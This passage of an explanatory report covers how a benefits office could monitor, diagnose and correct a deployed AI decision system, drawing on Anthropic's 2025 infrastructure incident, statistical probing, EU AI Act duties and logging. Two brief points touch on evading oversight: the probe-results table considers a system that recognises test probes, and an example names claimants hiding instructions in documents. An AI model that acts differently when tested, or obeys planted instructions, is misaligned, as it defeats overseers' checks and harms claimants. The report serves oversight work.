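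| Corrupted output | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in some English answers, and obvious errors in some code | Reversed on 2 September |
| Faulty choice of words | 25–26 August | A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration | Reversed from 4 to 12 September |

The misrouting at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests over its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. For customers who used Claude through other companies, the peak was 0.18% on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

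The compiler bug was the hardest to reproduce. Whether it appeared depended on batch size, which operations ran before and after, and whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until Anthropic removed the workaround, believing the underlying problem was fixed.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from the usual ones. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect the increase to that day's routing change. Different users saw different symptoms on different platforms, and many saw none. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

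Anthropic's own tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The misrouting would have been hard to detect anyway, because correctly routed requests diluted its effect on the average score. Anthropic doesn't report how much worse the misrouted answers were, but if they scored 40% on a test instead of 60%, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the average score by 0.16 points. Detecting that drop would take about 735,000 test questions, compared with about 1,800 if 16% of requests were misrouted. If the tests had grouped answers by the kind of server that produced them, about 47 answers from the wrong servers would have been enough.

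About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more than others because the routing was "sticky", so follow-ups to a misrouted request were likely to go to the same wrong server.

Stickiness also makes probes less reliable. Suppose the benefits office sends 300 probes. If each has an independent 0.8% chance of going to a faulty server, the chance that at least one does is about 91%. But if all 300 come from one account, and the first determines where the rest go, the chance is only 0.8%, no matter how many probes follow. The office would usually conclude that the service was working, and in rare cases that it was completely broken.

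Spreading the 300 probes over 30 accounts would help. If the correlation between probes from one account were 0.9, they would be equivalent to about 33 independent probes, with a 23% chance of reaching a faulty server. Anthropic mentions stickiness only for follow-ups, so starting a new session for each probe might be enough, but other providers may tie a whole account to one group of servers. The office should vary the session, the account and the time of day. Real claims have the same problem, because a claim that needs several exchanges could go to the faulty server every time.

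Anthropic now plans to test quality continuously on its live systems, using tests that better distinguish working servers from broken ones. It says it still needs reports from users.

### From tested cases to untested ones

However many cases an auditor tries, two systems that agree on all of them may still disagree on any other case, and the test results cannot show which of the two the auditor has. Twenty yes-or-no facts allow more than a million different claims, so even a year of the office's real decisions would leave most combinations untried.

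To conclude anything about untested cases, the auditor has to assume something about how the system's behaviour varies between cases. Random sampling needs only the fairly weak assumption that the tested cases come from the same population as the rest and that the system treats them the same way. It lets the auditor estimate an upper limit on how many cases the system gets wrong, but doesn't show which ones. After 300 random checks without an error, about 200 decisions a month could still be wrong. The small district receives about that many claims, so the system could be deciding all of them wrongly.

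A stronger assumption is that the system decides similar claims alike. If the income limit is $1,500 and the system approves claimants with incomes of $900 and $1,000, it will presumably approve one with $950. This assumption is reasonable for a program that applies a written rule, but less so for a language model, which may respond to details that are not in any rule, as GPT-5.4-mini did to applicants' names in the hiring tests.

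The office can partly check this assumption with metamorphic tests, in which it changes irrelevant details of claims it has already tested and sees whether the decisions change. If 1% of the decisions change, the original results are a fair guide to how the system treats very similar claims, but if 10% change, each result tells the office little about any claim except the exact one tested. The check covers only the kinds of change that were tried.

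A condition can also be rare in the tests but common for some people. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that its makers tested mostly on clear roads but whose owner lives where it snows. The paper also proves that any feasible amount of sampling may miss a rule that depends on a sufficiently rare or secret condition.

### Systems that remember

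So far, we have assumed that the same claim has one right answer and one probability of approval. This assumption fails if the system remembers earlier conversations or adapts to its user. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that commercial assistants including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude now have persistent memory. For such a system, the probability of approval is p(*d* | *x*, *h*), where *h* is whatever the system has stored, so sending the same *x* every month no longer holds everything fixed.

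A probe from a new account tests the system with an empty memory, which may be unlike any real claimant's. An old account's memory may contain traces of earlier probes. If the office sends both halves of a matched pair from one account, the first can affect the second. To prevent this, the office could restore a saved copy of the memory before each probe, if the vendor allows it, or at least use separate accounts and send the two halves in random order.

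Sometimes the right answer differs between users, so no single list of right answers can serve for all of them. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025), language models decided which permissions to grant, either in the same way for everyone or according to each user's preferences. Each personalised model made 14,682 decisions, which the researchers compared with each user's own choices. Personalisation generally made the decisions safer, but one model, from Mistral, made more insecure decisions on sensitive tasks, which an average over users would not have shown.

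An overseer can still check whether a particular memory affected the answer when it shouldn't have. *ConMem* (2026) runs the same query with and without one stored memory. A language model then judges whether the memory changed the answer, and whether the change was useful, unnecessary or risky, for example because it relied on a fact about someone else. A benefits office could apply a stricter standard, under which a claimant's earlier documents may affect a decision but the tone of their last complaint should not. The office could compare decisions made with and without that complaint in memory, and treat any consistent difference as a deviation.

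A hundred stored memories, though, can be switched on and off in more than 10³⁰ combinations. Testing the memories one at a time would miss a fault that occurs only when two of them are on together.

### Access beyond inputs and outputs

More access can make a diluted fault visible. If the vendor shares records of which server handled each claim, the office can treat each group of servers as a subgroup. A list of recent changes would help it link a rise in complaints to a particular update, although Anthropic had such a list in August 2025 and still missed the connection. Dai, Raji and colleagues note that a company collecting complaints about its own system has this information and can act on it, but may also ignore what it finds. An outside body knows little beyond the complaints.

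Reading the prompt and the ordinary software around the model can reveal a special rule for one district without any test cases. The model's weights are much harder to interpret. Researchers can train a detector on the model's internal activations to recognise when a hidden condition is active, and Srivastava calculates how many cases an auditor with such a detector would need to estimate the system's average harm. The number grows with 1/γ², where γ is the detector's accuracy on cases with the condition plus its accuracy on cases without it, minus 1.

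If the detector is right 90% of the time on both kinds, γ is 0.8, and about 62,000 cases are enough to estimate the average to within five points with 95% confidence. At 60% accuracy, it would take 16 times as many. These are conservative upper bounds, but people could provide the same guarantee by checking about 740 random real decisions. The auditor also has to know how accurate the detector is, which is hard for a condition nobody has seen yet.

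A detector like this would probably be more useful for choosing which claims people should check first. Suppose a hidden condition affects 200 of the month's 20,000 claims, and the detector is right 90% of the time. It would flag 180 of the affected claims and 1,980 others, so about one in 12 of the claims reviewers checked would be affected, instead of one in 100.

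## From an alarm to its cause and a correction

An alarm shows the benefits office that a figure has changed, but not why. If approvals have fallen, a new version of the system may be stricter, more people may have sent complex claims, or the link to the wage records may have failed. The office can narrow down the possibilities by checking whether the results of its probes have changed too.

### Reading probes and outcomes together

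Each monitor can detect changes that the other misses, so the office should read their results together. The last column of the table gives a rough chance that the system has changed, assuming that it changes significantly in 2% of months and that each monitor has an 80% chance of detecting the change. In months without a system change, the probes still signal a change 5% of the time. The outcome monitor does so 25% of the time, mostly because different claims have arrived.

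| Probes | Outcomes | Likely explanations | Chance of a system change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved | Moved | The system has probably changed | 51% |
| Steady | Moved | Intake changed, the fault affects claims unlike any probe, or the system recognised the probes | 1% |
| Moved | Steady | The change is small, something offsets it, or it affects only unusual claims | 8% |
| Steady | Steady | There is no deviation, or it is too small, hidden or as old as the baseline | 0.1% |

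Even when both monitors signal, the chance of a real change is only about 51%, because real changes are rare and intake changes are common. If the probes are resent and signal again, the chance rises to about 94%, provided the second result is independent of the first. If standardising the approval rate to a fixed mix of claims cut the outcome monitor's mistaken signals from 25% of months to 10%, the 51% would become 72%.

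The 1% in the second row depends on the probes working. If the system recognised most of them as tests, so that they detected only one change in ten, the figure would be about 6%. Most of these alarms would still come from intake changes, but the office shouldn't dismiss one just because the probe results look normal.

The approval rate on probes can shift while the rate on real claims barely changes, because probe sets often include many borderline claims. Suppose a new version refuses everyone within $10 of the income limit. If 20 of the office's 300 probes fall in that range, the probe approval rate drops by almost seven points. If only 20 of a month's 20,000 real claims do, 20 people lose their benefits, but the real approval rate drops by 0.1 points, which no alarm would catch.

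Even if neither the synthetic test results nor the outcome statistics change, the system could have had a fault since launch, so people should keep checking some decisions when there is no alarm.

### Finding the cause

It makes sense to start by reading the log, which is the easiest check. The office can see whether somebody left the probes in the approval figures, whether a field suddenly filled with zeros, and which version made each decision. It can also look for the day the fall began. If somebody edited the prompt that morning, the edit is a likely cause.

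Next, the office can rerun recent claims on the stored version that it used before the fall. Suppose complex claims rose from 30% of the total in June to 35% in July, and a new version approves 24% of them instead of 32%. Running both versions on both months' claims gives these approval rates:

| | June's claims | July's claims |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 60.0% | 58.0% |
| New version | 57.6% | 55.2% |

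The approval rate fell by 4.8 points. On July's claims, the new version's approval rate is 2.8 points lower than the old one's, which means 560 fewer people approved. The remaining two points come from the increase in complex claims.

The split depends slightly on the order of the comparison. On June's claims, the version change accounts for only 2.4 points, because June had fewer complex claims for it to affect. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses Shapley values, which average each cause's contribution over every possible order. Here the Shapley values are 2.6 points for the system and 2.2 for the intake.

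If the provider has retired the old model, the office can't fill in the top right cell. But it can still run the new version on June's claims and compare the results with the decisions it saved in June, provided it restores the records as they stood then.

The third step is to compare subgroups, which in this example would lead the office to the complex claims. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a method called SHIFT that first checks whether any sizeable subgroup has lost a lot of accuracy. It looks for the particular facts that explain the loss only if it finds such a subgroup. An expert has to choose in advance the smallest subgroup and the smallest loss worth finding, which keeps the search from producing a long list of trivial differences.

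To find out which decisions were right, which the steps above don't show, the office needs reviewers to decide a random sample of claims from the original files, without seeing the system's draft or the official's decision. The office should also mix claims from before and after the suspected change, so that reviewers don't know which are under suspicion.

With 300 claims from each period, the office has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 10% to 18%. Smaller rises will often go unnoticed. If each claim takes an hour, the work takes 600 hours. For some of the claims, two people should each make a decision independently. If they disagree on 8% of these, many of the system's apparent errors may be cases on which careful officials differ.

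Dolin and colleagues propose a different order of steps for monitoring medical models. They test first for a change in the data and, if they find one, for a loss of accuracy. They then identify the affected patients so that people can label more of those cases and recalibrate the model. This works for a model that stays fixed, but an office that rents its model could miss a new version if it waited for the data to change before checking accuracy.

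### Dividing a fall in accuracy among its causes

Once people have checked enough decisions from both periods, the office can also split a rise in the error rate into parts. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, propose a method called DISDE. It separates three possible causes:

- Cases that were already familiar but difficult have become more common.
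- The right answers for similar cases have changed.
- New or previously rare kinds of case have arrived, and the model handles them badly.

A fair comparison of error rates needs the same mix of cases in both periods. DISDE therefore constructs a *shared mix*, which gives most weight to cases that are common in both. If *p*(*x*) is the old share of cases with facts *x* and *q*(*x*) is the new share, the shared mix is proportional to

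*p*(*x*)*q*(*x*) / (*p*(*x*) + *q*(*x*))

When each case includes many facts, nobody can calculate these shares directly, so the researchers train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If there are equal numbers of each, a case's weight is the classifier's estimate of the chance that it came from the other period, so a case that clearly belongs to its own period counts for little.

Suppose complex claims rise from 30% to 50% of the benefits office's total. The error rate stays at 5% on simple claims but rises from 20% to 30% on complex ones. The shared mix is about 39% complex claims.

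| Mix of claims | Error rates used | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 9.5% |
| Shared | Old | 10.9% |
| Shared | New | 14.8% |
| New | New | 17.5% |

The middle step, from 10.9% to 14.8%, holds the mix fixed, so its 3.9 points come from the higher error rate on complex claims. The other two steps total 4.1 points and come from the change in mix. Cai and colleagues warn against reading much into how those 4.1 points divide between familiar and new cases, because the division is somewhat arbitrary.

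Researchers tested DISDE on models that use US census data to predict whether a person has a job. A model trained in West Virginia was right 70% of the time in that state but 61% of the time in Maryland. DISDE attributed much of the drop to a difference between the states in how the recorded facts relate to employment. The researchers had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and tends to be higher in Maryland. When they added it and retrained the model on West Virginia data alone, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

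They also built two models from data with too many young people, and each needed a different correction:

| Training data | Main source of the loss | Correction | Accuracy on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people up to 25 | Kinds of people the model had rarely seen | Collect data on all ages | 66% to 73% |
| Too many people up to 25 | Mix of people, including familiar but harder cases | Reweight the existing data | 69% to 80% |

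These results are encouraging, but the researchers created the problems themselves, so they knew what to look for. In practice, a loss from a changed relationship could mean that the rules have changed or that the data lack an important fact. At the benefits office, it could also mean that a new version decides differently, because DISDE assumes a fixed model. The office should therefore rerun the claims on the stored version first, then use DISDE to explain any remaining loss.

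A correction can also reduce one part of the loss while increasing another. In a test on satellite images, Cai and colleagues examined a training method that makes the model represent old and new images similarly. The method reduced the loss from the change in images but increased the loss from the changed relationship, and accuracy on new images was no better than with ordinary training. After any correction, the office should check the total error rate as well as the part it meant to fix.

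### Rolling back, suspending and reopening decisions

If a new version caused the fault, the quickest correction is usually to roll back to the last version that passed its tests. The office should first save the faulty version's prompt, settings and logs, or it may never find the cause. Rolling back won't help if the intake changed, and it can do harm if the rules changed, because the old version may apply last year's income limit.

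If no good version is available, the office can suspend the system, but officials would have to decide all 20,000 claims a month. A partial suspension is often enough. In the July example, the fault makes the system refuse too many complex claims, so officials could decide afresh only the complex claims it refuses, about 5,300 a month. The system could still decide simple claims and approve complex ones. Delay also does harm, because the new version refuses about 130 extra people every week.

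Stopping the fault doesn't help people the system has already refused. Suppose the old and new versions disagree on 840 of July's claims, including 700 that the new version refused and the old one would have approved. Officials can review those 700 first. The old version may have been wrong about some of them, so a person has to make each new decision. Officials should also check a sample of the claims both versions refused, in case both made the same mistake.

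The office shouldn't rely on appeals to find these people. In the earlier example, claimants appealed 5% of refusals, and at that rate appeals would identify only 35 of the 700. The office also has to reopen decisions made before the alarm, because an alarm usually sounds some time after the fault begins. The version recorded with each decision shows how far back to go.

The remaining 140 claims are harder to correct. The new version approved them and the old one would not have, so some people may have received money by mistake. The law determines whether the office can or should ask for it back, and a claimant who answered every question honestly has a strong case for keeping it.

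### Legal duties in the European Union and the United States

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the *provider*, which develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. The Act treats systems that decide who can receive essential public benefits as high-risk. If the benefits office were in the EU, it would be a deployer, and its vendor would usually be the provider.

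| Article | Who | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life, following a written plan |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, report risks and suspend use if necessary |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities and investigate them |

*Article 72*, from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, notes that the provider's data may come from deployers. The vendor may therefore need the office's outcome statistics to meet its duty.

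According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, a deployer with reason to think that a system may present a risk, even when used as instructed, must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and stop using the system for the time being. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities. The article doesn't set a minimum size for a deviation, so the office still has to choose its own alarm thresholds.

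Under the EU AI Act, providers normally have at most 15 days to report a serious incident, counted from when they or, where applicable, the deployer became aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement (*Article 73*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). A wrong refusal isn't automatically a serious incident, though systematic discrimination could be one. A blind review of 600 claims could easily take longer than 15 days, but the Act allows an incomplete first report.

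Article 73 also bars a provider investigating a serious incident from altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, unless it has first told the authorities. A provider that wants to experiment with the faulty version should therefore notify them first and keep an untouched copy.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of these rules. Article 26 now applies from 2 December 2027 to uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by EU product-safety laws. The regulation didn't postpone Articles 72 and 73, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date remains 2 August 2026. But the regulation did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements that providers must monitor their systems against, so it is unclear how much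 Articles 72 and 73 require before December 2027. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans isn't due until 2 September 2027.

If a system entered service before the high-risk rules apply, they generally cover it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A benefits office that launched its system in 2026 and left its design unchanged could have almost four years before the rules apply to it.

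According to Dolin and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration's guidelines for medical software emphasise continued evaluation, including statistically valid monitoring of performance in real use. Guidelines aren't legally binding, and practice seems to lag well behind them. In a review that Dolin and colleagues cite, only 9% of registered AI tools had a surveillance plan. That figure doesn't show how many companies monitor their tools without a plan, or have a plan but don't follow it.

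### Monitoring in practice

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has collected practitioners' accounts of why monitoring is difficult. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published as NIST AI 800-4, draw on three workshops from April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. About 200 outside experts attended, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The study divides monitoring into six categories:

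| Category | What it monitors | Example at the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Approvals of complex claims fall |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | The link to wage records fails |
| Human factors | How people and the system work together | Officials stop reading drafts closely |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Claimants hide instructions in documents |
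| Compliance | Laws, standards and rules | The office deletes logs too early |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Eligible people stop applying |

Human factors came up proportionally more often in the workshop than in the papers, and security less often. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. The participants chose to attend, so their comments are better evidence that a problem exists than of how common it is.

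Participants had no trusted standards for choosing methods, and one said practitioners ignore the uncertainty in their measurements. Suitable measures also vary between uses, which makes shared tools hard to build. Organisations struggle to hire qualified staff and to do human checks fast enough to keep up with rapid releases, and competition discourages them from spending time on oversight. Vendors and their customers often each have information the other needs.

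One participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". The benefits office can avoid that problem by deciding in advance who investigates an alarm, who can suspend the system and who contacts the people it has refused.

### How much to log

Fuller logs make every step of the diagnosis easier, but a benefits claim can contain medical details, family disputes and bank records. Deleting names gives limited protection. Rao and colleagues cite research on AI agents in which timestamps and activity details could identify an agent's user even though the recorded identifier could not.

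The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs would be too short to find some faults. If one employer's former staff send five claims a month, six months of logs contain only 30 of their claims. Finding a 20-point fall when checking 1,000 subgroups takes about 144 claims, so the office would delete most of the claims it needed before it had enough.

Storage costs little, because a month's claims fill 100 gigabytes if each file takes five megabytes. Staff time and the damage from a leak are bigger concerns, and both grow with the amount of sensitive material the office keeps.

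A reasonable compromise is to keep a short record of every claim for several years, with the version, the main facts, the draft and the final decision. The office could delete the full working material, such as the prompt and the documents the system retrieved, after six months for most claims and keep it longer for a random sample. A 5% sample would include only ten claims a month from the small district, so keeping 50 from each of the 50 districts, or 2,500 in all, would be better.

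The 2026 amendments allow deployers of high-risk systems in the EU to use data on ethnicity or health to detect bias, but only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic data, isn't enough. Matched pairs will often be enough to test the effect of a name, but not to find faults such as misread foreign payslips, so the office would have a good argument for using real data to find those faults. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

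The office should suspend routine deletion as soon as an alarm sounds, whatever schedule it chooses. Otherwise it may lose the files of the first people affected while it is still looking for the cause.
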